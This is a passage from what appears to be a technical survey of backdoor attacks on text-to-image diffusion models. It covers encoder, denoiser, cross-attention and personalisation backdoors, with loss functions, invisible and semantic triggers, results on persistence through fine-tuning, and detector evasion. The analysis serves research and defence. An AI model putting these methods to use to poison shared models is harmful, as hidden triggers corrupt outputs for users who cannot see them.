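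Chou and colleagues blame the frozen text encoder, and the averaging argument from BadDiffusion supports them. Sampling starts from the same kind of noise with or without the trigger, so at the first step the denoiser can distinguish the two cases only by the encoding. If $c$ and $c'$ were identical, the training data would pair that encoding with its own picture half the time and with the target the other half, and the best denoiser would reproduce that mixture. The attack would fail because the trigger would often produce an ordinary picture and clean prompts would often produce the target.

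The "anonymous" result is suggestive because the word is the same in both datasets, but the datasets differ in size and subject. The backdoored model's image quality, measured by FID, was slightly better than the clean model's on the portraits, but not on the Pokémon pictures.

### Backdoors in the text encoder

An attacker who can modify the text encoder can change how it encodes chosen prompts. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) fine-tuned only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In their opening example, the prompt describes a boat on a lake, but one Latin "o" is replaced with a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same but has a different character code. The altered encoder encodes this prompt as a request for the singer Rick Astley, and the unmodified denoiser generates an image of him.

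The training compares the altered encoder $\tilde E$ with a frozen copy of the original, $E$:

$$L = d\big(E(w),\, \tilde E(w)\big) + b\; d\big(E(y),\, \tilde E(v')\big)$$

In this loss, $w$ is a clean prompt, $v'$ is a prompt with the trigger, $y$ is the text of the target, $d$ measures how far apart two encodings are, and $b$ is a weight. The first term keeps the encodings of clean prompts where they were, and the second moves the encodings of triggered prompts onto that of the target. The loss uses no images or noise. Its second term closely resembles a poisoned training example for a classifier, except that the false label is a vector.

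The target can be a fixed text that replaces the user's prompt, or the user's own prompt with an attribute added, for example to make every picture black and white. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds. Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors into one encoder, each with its own trigger character, and the triggers still reliably produced their targets. As the number of fixed-text backdoors grew, the triggered encodings matched their targets less closely. Results on clean prompts were hardly worse, and the FID improved. The researchers also used the encoder with its partner, an image encoder trained to match pictures with text, to classify photographs. The original pair classified 69.8 per cent correctly, and the altered encoders did only slightly worse.

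These results are hard to compare with those of other attacks because Struppek and colleagues don't report an attack success rate. They argue that a single rate cannot easily describe how a generator behaves, and instead measure how closely the images match the target text.

They also report that parts of the original prompt sometimes remained in the picture, that some prompts needed more than one replaced letter, and that added attributes sometimes had no effect on celebrities with a very distinctive appearance. The approach is also inherently limited to targets that text can describe and the existing denoiser can draw.

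A backdoor in the encoder carries over to any system that uses the encoder. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search engine without further changes. They ran the same query 32 times, changing only the trigger character, and the engine returned pictures close to each trigger's target. The method can also be used for protection. Struppek and colleagues made the encoder ignore words associated with nudity by mapping them to an empty text, although indirect phrases such as "taking a shower" could still lead to nude pictures.

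### Backdoors in the denoiser

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left the text encoder unchanged. Their attack, BadT2I, uses a zero-width space as its trigger. This character is meaningless and invisible on the screen, but the text encoder still registers it. A trigger can therefore affect the model without being visible to readers, while a visible word can have little effect, as "anonymous" had on the Pokémon captions.

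The simplest version makes the model paint a fixed patch into the top left of the picture. Let $z^p_t$ be the noisy latent of a training picture with the patch pasted in, $z_t$ that of an ordinary picture, and $\hat\epsilon$ a frozen copy of the clean denoiser. The loss is a weighted sum of

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^p_t, t, c') - \epsilon\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

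The first term is VillanDiffusion's caption term, with a patched picture as the target. The second term keeps the model's behaviour on clean prompts close to the original model's.

Zhai and colleagues also tried mixing poisoned pairs into the training data without the frozen copy. This plain data poisoning was enough to plant the backdoor, and the patch became more exact as the poison rate rose. An attacker who also controls the training can add the frozen copy, which gave a better FID and a more exact patch at every setting.

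To replace an object, such as a dog with a cat, the researchers take a cat picture and change "cat" to "dog" in its caption. They add the trigger and train on

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{dog, triggered}}) - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t, c_{\text{cat}})\rVert^2$$

where $z_t$ is now the noisy cat picture. The correct answer is what the clean model would predict for the honest caption. With only 250 pictures of each object, training on the true noise could make the model overfit to those particular pictures, whereas the frozen copy already knows about cats in general. The style version works the same way, except that the frozen copy receives the prompt with a phrase such as "oil painting" added.

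Classifiers trained for the purpose judged whether each picture showed the target:

| Target | FID on clean prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 12.97 | – |
| Patch: landscape | 13.00 | 97.8% |
| Patch: drawn face | 13.30 | 88.5% |
| Patch: letter M | 13.44 | 98.8% |
| Cat instead of dog | 12.75 | 65.8% |
| Bicycle instead of motorbike | 12.95 | 73.0% |
| Black-and-white photo | 13.16 | 75.7% |
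| Watercolour | 13.25 | 60.1% |
| Oil painting | 13.16 | 64.9% |

The model learned patches more reliably than objects or styles, and with a quarter as many training steps. A user checking the FID would not notice the backdoor in any of these cases.

The object backdoor also worked on words with related meanings. With the trigger in the prompt, "puppy" produced a kitten, although "puppy" never occurred in the backdoor training. In cross-attention maps, the parts of the picture that responded most to the trigger were the corner with the patch for the patch backdoor; the nose, whiskers and ears for the cat; and the whole picture for the style.

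Ordinary words made a worse trigger at first. When plain data poisoning used the phrase "I love diffusion" as the trigger, prompts with only some of its words also produced the patch. Zhai and colleagues fixed this by adding clean examples whose prompts contained part of the phrase, or the whole phrase in the wrong place. After that, only the complete phrase at the start of the prompt produced the patch.

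### Backdoors in a personalised word

Personalisation methods teach a model a new concept, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of pictures paired with a phrase. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, turned these methods into an attack by supplying pictures that don't match the phrase. For example, an attacker might teach the model that "beautiful car" means one particular Chow Chow.

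They compared two methods. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary and leaves the denoiser unchanged. In its basic form it searches for the entry's vector $v$:

$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v))\rVert^2$$

where $z_t$ comes from the mismatched pictures and $c(v)$ is the encoding of a prompt containing the new entry. DreamBooth uses the same loss but keeps the words' existing encodings and adjusts the denoiser. Either way, the loss is again the ordinary one on false pairs.

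With four to six pictures of the target, Textual Inversion succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time for two trigger phrases and five kinds of object. DreamBooth's success rate ranged from 44 to 100 per cent. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between meanings. DreamBooth has to make "car" mean a dog in one phrase while it still means a car elsewhere, whereas Textual Inversion adds a new dictionary entry that has no earlier meaning to overcome.

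A new entry also has no effect on prompts that don't contain it. The phrase "beautiful car" can be a single entry, separate from the entries for "beautiful" and "car", which keep their meanings. A single made-up word was a more noticeable trigger. After the researchers taught the model that such a word meant a particular can, prompts combining it with "car" produced cars with the can's texture.

DreamBooth severely damaged the models' response to prompts without the trigger. When prompted for ordinary objects, its ten backdoored models produced the right kind of object, on average, between 6 per cent (fridges) and 43 per cent (dogs) of the time. The clean model did so 94 to 100 per cent of the time, and the models altered by Textual Inversion did nearly as well. But Huang and colleagues don't include a model personalised with matching pictures, so some of the damage may come from how they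 ran DreamBooth rather than from the false pairs.

The researchers also mixed false pictures with true ones. Each training set had six pictures, some of a dog and the rest of the object that the phrase really names. The made-up word is written V here:

| Dog pictures out of six | Textual Inversion, "V car" | Textual Inversion, "V fridge" | DreamBooth, "V car" | DreamBooth, "V fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
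| 2 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

Slipping one or two pictures into another person's small collection would thus achieve almost nothing, whereas Pan and colleagues saw trigger amplification in larger datasets. In Textual Inversion, the one short embedding can probably represent only a single concept, so it represents the one that most of the pictures show.

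### Backdoors in the cross-attention weights

In each cross-attention layer, one matrix turns the encoded words into keys, which determine how strongly each position in the latent responds to each word. Another matrix turns the encoded words into values, which are what each word contributes at that position. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changed these matrices directly, without any training examples. A follow-up, *REDEditing* (2025), describes these matrices as storing the model's links between words and visual features.

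Let $W$ be one of the original matrices, $c_{tr}$ the encoding of the trigger and $c_{ta}$ that of the target. The new matrix $W^*$ is the $W'$ that minimises

$$\lVert W' c_{tr} - W c_{ta}\rVert^2 + \kappa\,\lVert W' - W\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the trigger's keys and values match those of the target, and the second limits the change to the matrix. This problem has an exact solution, so a computer can calculate it in one go. If the trigger is a single vector, the solution changes what the matrix does to any word $c$ in a simple way:

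$$W^* c = W c + \frac{c_{tr}\cdot c}{\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^2 + \kappa}\; W(c_{ta} - c_{tr})$$

For the trigger, the fraction is close to 1 when $\kappa$ is small, so its output moves almost all the way to the target's. The output for a word whose vector is at right angles to the trigger's doesn't move at all. Outputs for words in between move part of the way, including those for the words that make up the trigger. With "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a gun as the target, "beautiful" or "cat" alone could set off the backdoor. Wang and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the objective for each such word to keep its keys and values from changing.

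On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the edit took about a second and changed 2.2 per cent of the denoiser's parameters. With "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target, an image classifier found a zebra in all 1,000 test pictures, a higher success rate than any of three earlier attacks achieved in the same test. This result comes from a single trigger, target and plain prompt, "a photo of a beautiful cat", so it shows what the attack can do under easy conditions. The edited model's FID on clean prompts was 16.29, compared with 16.16 for the original. With five backdoors in one model, the success rate was still 99.5 per cent, but each added backdoor moved the model's ordinary pictures further from those of the clean model.

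The target can also be a picture that is hard to describe. Wang and colleagues use Textual Inversion, which takes about five minutes, to find an encoding that makes the model draw something like the picture. They then use that encoding as $c_{ta}$.

EvilEdit creates a prompt trigger without poisoning any training data, so it has no poison rate. However, the attacker must have the model's weights.

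### Survival under further training

People who download an image model often fine-tune it on their own pictures. Zhai and colleagues tested whether this removes a backdoor, using a model that generated the landscape patch. After 10,000 further steps on ordinary captioned pictures, the MSE between the generated patch and the target patch was 0.068, which they consider low. The backdoor survived, probably because ordinary captions don't contain the trigger, so the loss barely penalizes the backdoor during fine-tuning.

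They then added the trigger to some of the captions during fine-tuning but kept the ordinary pictures. When the trigger was at the start of the caption, as in the attack, the backdoor quickly disappeared and the MSE rose to that of a clean model. When the trigger was at random positions, the backdoor weakened only gradually. A defender who knows the trigger and its position can therefore remove the backdoor easily, but a user who is only adapting the model will probably leave it in.

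This experiment covered one patch, and the further training drew on the same large collection of pictures as the attack, so it doesn't show what happens to object or style backdoors, or what happens after training on very different pictures. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing the second case when they fine-tuned an EvilEdit model on Pokémon pictures. They report that the backdoor remained highly effective, but their figures are inconsistent. The introduction gives a success rate of up to 90 per cent after 1,500 steps and a later section gives up to 80 per cent, while the accompanying graph runs to 15,000 steps.

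Struppek and colleagues point out that applications usually use the text encoder unchanged, so fine-tuning the denoiser would leave a backdoor in the encoder intact.

### Later attacks and newer models

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, criticise existing attacks for relying on unnatural prompts that people can't easily read. This criticism is fair for made-up words, but a user might well type "beautiful car" or "beautiful cat". *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that alters cross-attention so that it responds to a meaning instead of fixed words. *STEDiff* reports that attacks that fine-tune the model have redundancy over both space and time, which suggests that an attacker could manage with less training.

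A prompt trigger can affect the denoiser's noise predictions more at some stages of generation than at others, even though the encoded prompt is the same at every step. *Backdoor Sentinel* compared the predictions at neighbouring steps for several of these attacks. They changed smoothly with clean prompts but jumped at particular stages with triggered prompts.

There is much less evidence on newer models. Struppek, Zhai and Chou and their colleagues all used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and EvilEdit's main results are for version 1.5. Attacks on Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, such as the one in Tuning Just Enough, show that the general approach also works on these models, but the individual methods may need changes. An attacker who alters only one of Stable Diffusion 3's text encoders leaves the other two encodings of the prompt unaffected. The model's transformer also processes words and picture together,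 so the words' vectors change from layer to layer. EvilEdit's formula assumes one fixed encoding for the trigger, so it would have to be modified for this model.

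## How can the target be an object, a style or another concept?

A backdoored classifier outputs only a label, so the attack succeeds if that label is the attacker's target, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. If a text-to-image model's trigger is meant to turn dogs into cats, the prompt "a dog on a red sofa" should produce a cat but keep the red sofa. Many different pictures would meet both requirements, so no single image can serve as the correct answer. TrojDiff's class targets, such as horses, also allow many correct pictures, but its models take no prompt, so they have nothing else to preserve.

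### Five kinds of target

Lin and colleagues sort the targets of existing attacks into five types, whereas classifiers have only one. For the prompt "a dog on a red sofa", the types could look like this:

| Target type | What the triggered prompt should produce |
|---|---|
| Fixed image | The same portrait of a cat every time, whatever the prompt |
| Patch | A dog on a red sofa, with a small logo in one corner of the picture |
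| Added object | A dog and a zebra on a red sofa |
| Replaced object | A cat on a red sofa |
| Added style | A black-and-white photo of a dog on a sofa |

Words can describe the last three, and the attacks that produce them mostly follow one pattern. For each prompt $p$, the attacker writes a second prompt $A(p)$ that honestly describes the picture they want. They then train the model to treat the triggered prompt $p'$ as if it were $A(p)$:

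$$\lVert f_\theta(p') - f(A(p))\rVert^2 + w\,\lVert f_\theta(p) - f(p)\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the output of some part of the clean model, $f_\theta$ is the output of the same part of the backdoored model, and $w$ is a weight. The second term preserves the model's behaviour on clean prompts. Rickrolling applies both terms to the text encoder, with its own measure of distance, and BadT2I applies them to the denoiser. EvilEdit applies the first term to the cross-attention matrices and limits how much those matrices change. No prompt can specify the exact pixels of a fixed image or patch, so for those targets the attacker trains on the target picture.

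The choice of $A$ determines how much of the user's prompt the model still follows. For the prompt "a dog on a red sofa", if $A$ only changes "dog" to "cat", the model learns to draw a cat on a red sofa. If $A$ always replaces the whole prompt with "a cat", the model learns to ignore the sofa.

### Measuring success without a correct picture

MSE works only for fixed images and patches, so the other types need a different way to check whether a generated picture matches the target. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of target, which Lin and colleagues consider slow and inflexible. EvilEdit used a ready-made image classifier, but its categories are often narrower than the target. The classifier also gives each picture only one label, even if it shows several things.

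Lin and colleagues instead use GPT-4o to break the prompt down into objects and details, turn each into a yes-or-no question, and answer the questions from the picture. In their example, the prompt is "A furry cat is in an orange suitcase" and the target is a black-and-white photo. One question is whether the picture is a black-and-white photo, and the share of pictures that pass is the attack success rate. Four more are whether there is a cat, whether it is furry, whether there is a suitcase, and whether the cat is in the suitcase. The share of "yes" answers to these four is the preservation rate. The suitcase's colour is left out because a successful black-and-white picture could not show it. On clean prompts, the same method covers every detail, including colour, and gives an accuracy score.

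The preservation rate and the success rate should be read together. In the sofa example, a cat on a lawn would count as a success even though none of the other details were preserved, while a dog on a red sofa would preserve them all but count as a failure. A backdoor that never worked would therefore have a high preservation rate, probably around 84 per cent on this benchmark, because most of the models get about that share of details right on clean prompts.

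### Turning dogs into cats

Lin and colleagues planted five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each backdoor was meant to replace a dog with a cat.

| Attack | Success, judged by GPT-4o | Success, judged by a classifier | Preservation rate | Accuracy on clean prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 95.4% | 5.5% | 83.4% | 19.3 |
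| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 76.3% | 30.3% | 84.3% | 18.4 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 37.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 17.7 |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 43.3% | 60.2% | 70.9% | 38.3 |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 24.8% | 82.2% | 83.9% | 18.0 |

Rickrolling almost always produced a cat and almost never kept anything else from the prompt, because Lin and colleagues chose a version of the attack that replaces the user's whole prompt with a fixed text. That version works as designed, but it doesn't really belong in a comparison of ways to replace one object. EvilEdit comes closest to replacing only the dog, though it failed in about four out of ten pictures. In its developers' own test, which used a much simpler prompt, it succeeded every time.

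The classifier found fewer cats than GPT-4o did. It found 99 per cent as many for Rickrolling, 86 per cent for Textual Inversion, 84 per cent for DreamBooth, and only about 61 per cent for BadT2I and EvilEdit. The preservation rates rise in the same order. The likely reason is that the classifier gives each image only one label, which is sometimes for another object in the image, such as a sofa, instead of the cat. Success rates measured with such a classifier therefore favour attacks that draw the target and leave out the rest of the prompt.

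The attacks also differ greatly in cost. EvilEdit took 17 seconds, Rickrolling about five minutes and BadT2I nearly four hours.

### Styles, added objects and fixed images

For the black-and-white style, Lin and colleagues used the version of Rickrolling that keeps the user's prompt and adds an attribute to it. It succeeded 96.3 per cent of the time, and its preservation rate rose to 65.9 per cent. They suggest that the remaining loss comes from the trigger, a foreign character that replaces a letter, damaging a word in the prompt. BadT2I, whose invisible trigger leaves the words intact, succeeded 91.3 per cent of the time and preserved 90.7 per cent of the other details.

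No earlier attack had aimed to add an object, so Lin and colleagues adapted two existing attacks. With BadT2I's method, they made a prompt about dogs also produce a zebra, and with EvilEdit's, they turned one dog into three. They show example pictures but no success rates, so it is unknown how reliably this works.

Lin and colleagues tested four attacks that had a fixed image as the target and a trigger in the starting noise, using a small CIFAR-10 model and a poison rate of 10 per cent. BadDiffusion had an MSE of 0.02, VillanDiffusion 0.03 and TrojDiff 0.07, while an attack with an invisible trigger had the worst MSE, 0.095, and the worst FID, 58. TrojDiff's developers had reported an MSE of about 0.00001 for their Mickey Mouse target, so the benchmark may not show every attack at its best. VillanDiffusion's caption attack on Stable Diffusion, with the trigger "latte coffee", copied its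 target more exactly than any of the noise attacks, with an MSE of 0.001. Lin and colleagues conclude that the caption attack sacrifices image quality, because its FID was 28.8, compared with 13.5 for VillanDiffusion's noise attack. But the two figures come from different models trained on different pictures, so they can't support that conclusion.

Lin and colleagues also looked for neurons that react to the trigger, like the filters Gu and colleagues found in a backdoored digit classifier. At the start of generation, a few neurons in the early layers of the BadDiffusion model reacted much more strongly to triggered noise than to ordinary noise, but the difference then faded. This fading is consistent with an attack in which the sampler gradually removes the trigger. In a Stable Diffusion model backdoored with DreamBooth, no small group of neurons stood out, and the difference between triggered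 and clean prompts grew during generation.

### Are some targets easier because they don't conflict with the prompt?

BadT2I succeeded much more often with the black-and-white style than with the cat, and most often with a patch, at 99.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that targets are easier when they don't conflict with the prompt. A prompt about a dog usually doesn't mention colour or the corner of the picture, so the model can add a style or patch without contradicting it. To draw a cat, the model has to override the word "dog" in the prompt.

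The comparison uses the same attack, model and number of poisoned examples throughout, which makes it better evidence than a comparison between papers. However, the cat backdoor was trained for less than half as long as the style backdoor, so it may just have needed more training.

Zhai and colleagues' original BadT2I experiments support only part of the explanation. Patches were the easiest target there too, but replacing objects worked about as well as changing the style. Black and white worked best of the three styles, and it was the only one Lin and colleagues tested. It may be unusually easy for the model to produce and for a judge to recognise.

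An attack can also succeed when its target conflicts with the prompt. Rickrolling's success rate was almost the same for the cat and for the style, because its altered encoder removes the word "dog" before the denoiser can use it. Conflict therefore seems to matter mainly for attacks that leave the original word in place and train the denoiser to disregard it. DreamBooth is another such attack, and Huang and colleagues likewise attributed its weaker results to competition between old and new meanings. A direct test would use a style backdoor on prompts that name a different style, such as "an oil painting of a dog", but Lin and colleagues report no such test.

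### A trigger defined by meaning

In the attacks so far, the target is a concept but the trigger is a particular character, word or phrase. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes SemBD, in which the trigger is also a concept. In the main example, any wording of the idea of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard is the trigger, and the target is an astronaut wearing a backpack and riding a horse on Mars.

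Like EvilEdit, SemBD changes the cross-attention matrices, but it trains them for 800 rounds on several sentences with the same meaning. Leaving out some weights, the loss for each matrix is

$$\sum_i \lVert W' c_i - W c_{ta}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert W' s_j - W s_j\rVert^2$$

where $W$ is the original matrix and $W'$ the new one. The $c_i$ are the encodings of 11 versions of the trigger sentence, such as "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard", and $c_{ta}$ is the encoding of the target. The $s_j$ are encodings of fragments of the trigger sentences, which should keep their normal effect.

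Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar encodings. Multiplying two nearby encodings by the same matrix gives nearby results, so a sentence the attacker never used can still set off the backdoor. The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 new versions of the trigger sentence. All of them produced the target in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the success rate in SDXL averaged 99.8 per cent over six runs. Four other pairs of triggers and targets, including one with a bird on a branch as the trigger and a child with a gun in a school as the target, worked almost as reliably in both models.

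The same closeness causes false alarms, because a sentence with only part of the meaning also has a similar encoding. Without the second term of the loss, fragments of the trigger set off the backdoor 78 per cent of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81 per cent in SDXL. With $\lambda = 0.5$, these rates fell to 3.0 and 5.7 per cent. In a second test, the researchers used complete new sentences with one part of the meaning missing or changed, and here some of the rates were much higher:

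| Change to the trigger | Example | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cat | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No chase | "The cat near the backyard is with a tiny butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No butterfly | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No yard | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Similar scene | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
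| Unrelated | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The trigger is therefore a range of meanings without a sharp boundary. In SDXL, a sentence with only a butterfly in a yard set off the backdoor more than a third of the time. The encodings explain part of the difference between the models. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the full trigger, the sentences without a cat scored 0.91 in SDXL and 0.66 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they are harder for SDXL to distinguish from the trigger. But similarity doesn't explain everything, since the sentences without a chase scored higher in SDXL, at 0.93, and set off the backdoor less often.

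SemBD's target replaces the whole scene, keeping nothing from the prompt, and doesn't quite fit any of the five target types. The researchers chose targets with several objects to avoid detection. When a triggered prompt leads to a single object, the attention patterns of its words are unusually similar, and some detectors check for this. One such detector caught every triggered prompt when the target was a single object, compared with 26 per cent when it was the astronaut and horse.

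The researchers also retested older attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Rickrolling succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time, close to its result in BackdoorDM. EvilEdit succeeded 100 per cent of the time, up from 61.1 per cent in BackdoorDM, and BadT2I 53.6 per cent, up from 40.3 per cent. EvilEdit was far behind Rickrolling in BackdoorDM but slightly ahead here, so a ranking from a single study is weak evidence of which attack is strongest.

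### Hundreds of backdoors in one model

People who share image models often modify a model that someone else has already modified, so one model could collect backdoors from several attackers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, simulated this with eight attackers who altered Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another, planting up to 500 backdoors in total. Each backdoor replaces one object with another only when its trigger word appears beside that object's name in the prompt. In one example, the trigger turns sunglasses into a sandwich.

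Altering many concepts can ruin a model, as Shan and colleagues found when they poisoned 250 concepts with Nightshade. The Hydra attack is designed to prevent this in two stages. It first searches a list of rare words for triggers, using the text encoder to score each candidate. A word scores well if it moves the encoding of "sunglasses" towards "sandwich". It scores lower if it distorts the rest of the prompt, affects other concepts, or moves many different prompts towards the same encoding.

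The attackers then fine-tune the text encoder and the denoiser. They add a small classifier that has to identify the backdoor in a prompt, if any, from the prompt's encoding. This encourages the encoder to encode each backdoor differently. The training set also includes prompts that use a trigger word in an unrelated sentence, each paired with an ordinary picture. These examples teach the model that the trigger word alone isn't enough to activate the backdoor, much as Zhai and colleagues used incomplete phrases to make their trigger more exact.

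The following results are for prompts from LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web. People judged whether each picture showed what it should:

| Attack | Backdoors | Success with trigger | Accuracy on clean prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 100.0% | 18.7 |
| Hydra | 50 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 18.9 |
| Hydra | 500 | 97.5% | 96.6% | 20.1 |
| Rickrolling | 50 | 74.2% | 91.3% | 21.4 |
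| Rickrolling | 500 | 62.7% | 80.8% | 22.5 |
| Nightshade | 50 | 81.8% | 83.2% | 22.1 |
| Nightshade | 500 | 86.7% | 59.1% | 21.6 |

The choice of trigger words and the training method both matter. With 50 backdoors, random trigger words and the full training method gave a success rate of 92.5 per cent, but accuracy on clean prompts fell to 45.3 per cent. Well-chosen words and ordinary fine-tuning gave a success rate of 85.0 per cent and an accuracy of 82.7 per cent. Success also depended on the trigger's position, falling from 98.8 per cent when the trigger was directly before the object to 88.7 per cent when it was at the end of the prompt.

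The evidence that 500 backdoors work is weaker than it appears from the table. For each model, people looked at only 100 pictures, with one person judging each, so they can't have checked most of the 500 backdoors. An automatic measure also gave a high success rate, 95.1 per cent, but its description doesn't seem to fit the scores. It counts a picture as correct if the picture matches its text better than the lowest-scoring quarter of clean pictures do. By that rule, about a quarter of the clean model's pictures should fail, yet the clean model scored 95.9 per cent.

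Results were less consistent for captions based on ImageNet categories. Accuracy on clean prompts was 97.8 per cent for the clean model but only 62.5 per cent with 50 Hydra backdoors. With 500 backdoors, accuracy was 91.6 per cent, although interference between backdoors should have lowered it further.

The comparison with older attacks may also be unreliable. EvilEdit's figures are identical to the last decimal for all three datasets in the study, which would be unlikely if they had been measured separately. VillanDiffusion almost never succeeded in this study, but it had a success rate of 90.8 per cent in the SemBD study, which used it for a single target.

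In another experiment, Wang and colleagues planted Hydra backdoors and then ran five other attacks on the same model. Hydra's success rate fell from 98.8 to 89.2 per cent, so the later attacks weakened the backdoors without removing them. Hydra also worked on newer models, succeeding 96.6 per cent of the time in SDXL and 94.7 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 result is some of the clearest evidence that concept backdoors carry over to diffusion transformers, at least when the attacker can train both the encoder and the denoiser.

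### Damage to related concepts

All these studies measure utility on a broad mix of clean prompts, so a backdoor could seriously harm a few concepts without changing the average score much. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked for such harm in concepts close to the target. They used Rickrolling to plant a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that makes pictures black and white when the trigger appears. When they asked for black-and-white pictures without the trigger, the model sometimes produced colour pictures or cartoons, which showed that the backdoor had damaged the model's ability to produce the target style on request.

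To measure the change in the text encoder, Chen and Zhu compared each prompt's encodings before and after the attack:

$$\text{drift}(p) = 1 - \cos\big(E(p),\, \tilde E(p)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the clean encoder and $\tilde E$ the backdoored one, and a drift of 0 means the direction of the encoding hasn't changed. They used 120 prompts that asked for the target style in various words, such as "grayscale photo", and 120 prompts with neutral words, such as "studio photo". With a backdoor for black-and-white pictures, the encodings of the style prompts drifted on average 9.4 times as far as those of the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 with a backdoor for blurry pictures and 1.5 with one for dogs.

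The training loss suggests a reason. Rickrolling moves triggered prompts onto the target's encoding in a frozen copy of the encoder. Only the clean training prompts hold the altered encoder's own encoding of "black and white photo" in place, and few of them are likely to mention that style. Chen and Zhu describe the result as a local distortion. If $x_0$ is the target and $\delta$ a small change of wording, the shift $\Delta f$ in the encoding is roughly

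$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\delta$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the shift changes from one wording to the next. Chen and Zhu argue that the target itself usually moves little, while $J$ becomes large around it. Their measurements support the second half of this. Near the target, small changes of wording altered the shift more than they did elsewhere, and most of the variation lay along a few directions. The first half fits less well with their opening example, in which the prompt that fails, "a black and white photo of a cat", uses almost the exact words of the target.

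They also checked the pictures with CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match images with text. For the black-and-white prompts, the match between prompt and picture fell by up to 0.10, about a third of its usual value. It hardly changed for the neutral prompts, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$). In the BackdoorDM benchmark, the same kind of Rickrolling backdoor got 86.2 per cent of the details in clean prompts right, the highest score of any attack in the style and object tests. The benchmark uses everyday captions, which seldom ask for black and white, so it could not have picked up the damage.

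For the dog backdoor, the pictures showed no significant difference between related and neutral prompts ($p = 0.83$). The worst tenth of the dog-related prompts lost slightly more than the worst tenth of the others, which Chen and Zhu describe as severe damage to particular prompts. But the gap is tiny (0.0185 compared with 0.0126), and it disappears among the worst 1 per cent. The evidence for harm to related concepts is therefore good for styles and weak for objects.

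How much a backdoor affects related prompts also depends on the attack method. When Chen and Zhu planted a black-and-white backdoor with Textual Inversion, which only adds a new dictionary entry, related prompts worked almost as well as before. They argue that disabling the trigger in a backdoored encoder would not remove the drift, because the affected prompts never contained the trigger.

The effect also occurs in image encoders of the kind that researchers build classifiers on. Chen and Zhu tested a poisoned encoder whose target was the lorikeet, a small parrot. The encodings of other birds shifted more than those of unrelated images, and even slightly more than those of lorikeets.

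## What happens with several kinds of trigger at once, or with outputs other than still images?

An image-editing model takes a picture and a written instruction, so an attacker can put a trigger in either or both. In the experiments so far, the second trigger added very little. Video consists of continuous numbers, as photographs do, and prompt triggers work in video models much as they do in image models. Words and molecules consist of separate categories, so changing their forward process requires a different construction.

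### A picture trigger and a text trigger in one model

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, planted pairs of triggers in InstructPix2Pix, an image-editing model built on Stable Diffusion. Each pair combined a pattern in the picture with a word or phrase in the text: a white box with "mignneko", glasses with "anonymous", and a stop sign with "latte coffee". The target output was a fixed image. They fine-tuned the model on captioned portraits, and for clean examples the correct output was the input portrait.

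The poisoned data came in two versions. In the "AND" version, every poisoned example contained both a picture trigger and a text trigger. The "OR" version had three equal-sized groups of poisoned examples, one with only the picture trigger, one with only the text trigger and one with both. The stated poison rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent apply to each group, so OR alters three times as many examples as AND at the same stated rate.

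#### Dividing the credit

For each test portrait, the researchers generated four outputs: one without triggers, one with each trigger alone, and one with both. They scored each output by its similarity to the target minus its similarity to the clean result, using CLIP's image features. Call the four scores $v_0$, $v_I$ (picture trigger), $v_T$ (text trigger) and $v_{IT}$ (both). The picture trigger's credit is then

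$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\,(v_I - v_0) + \tfrac12\,(v_{IT} - v_T)$$

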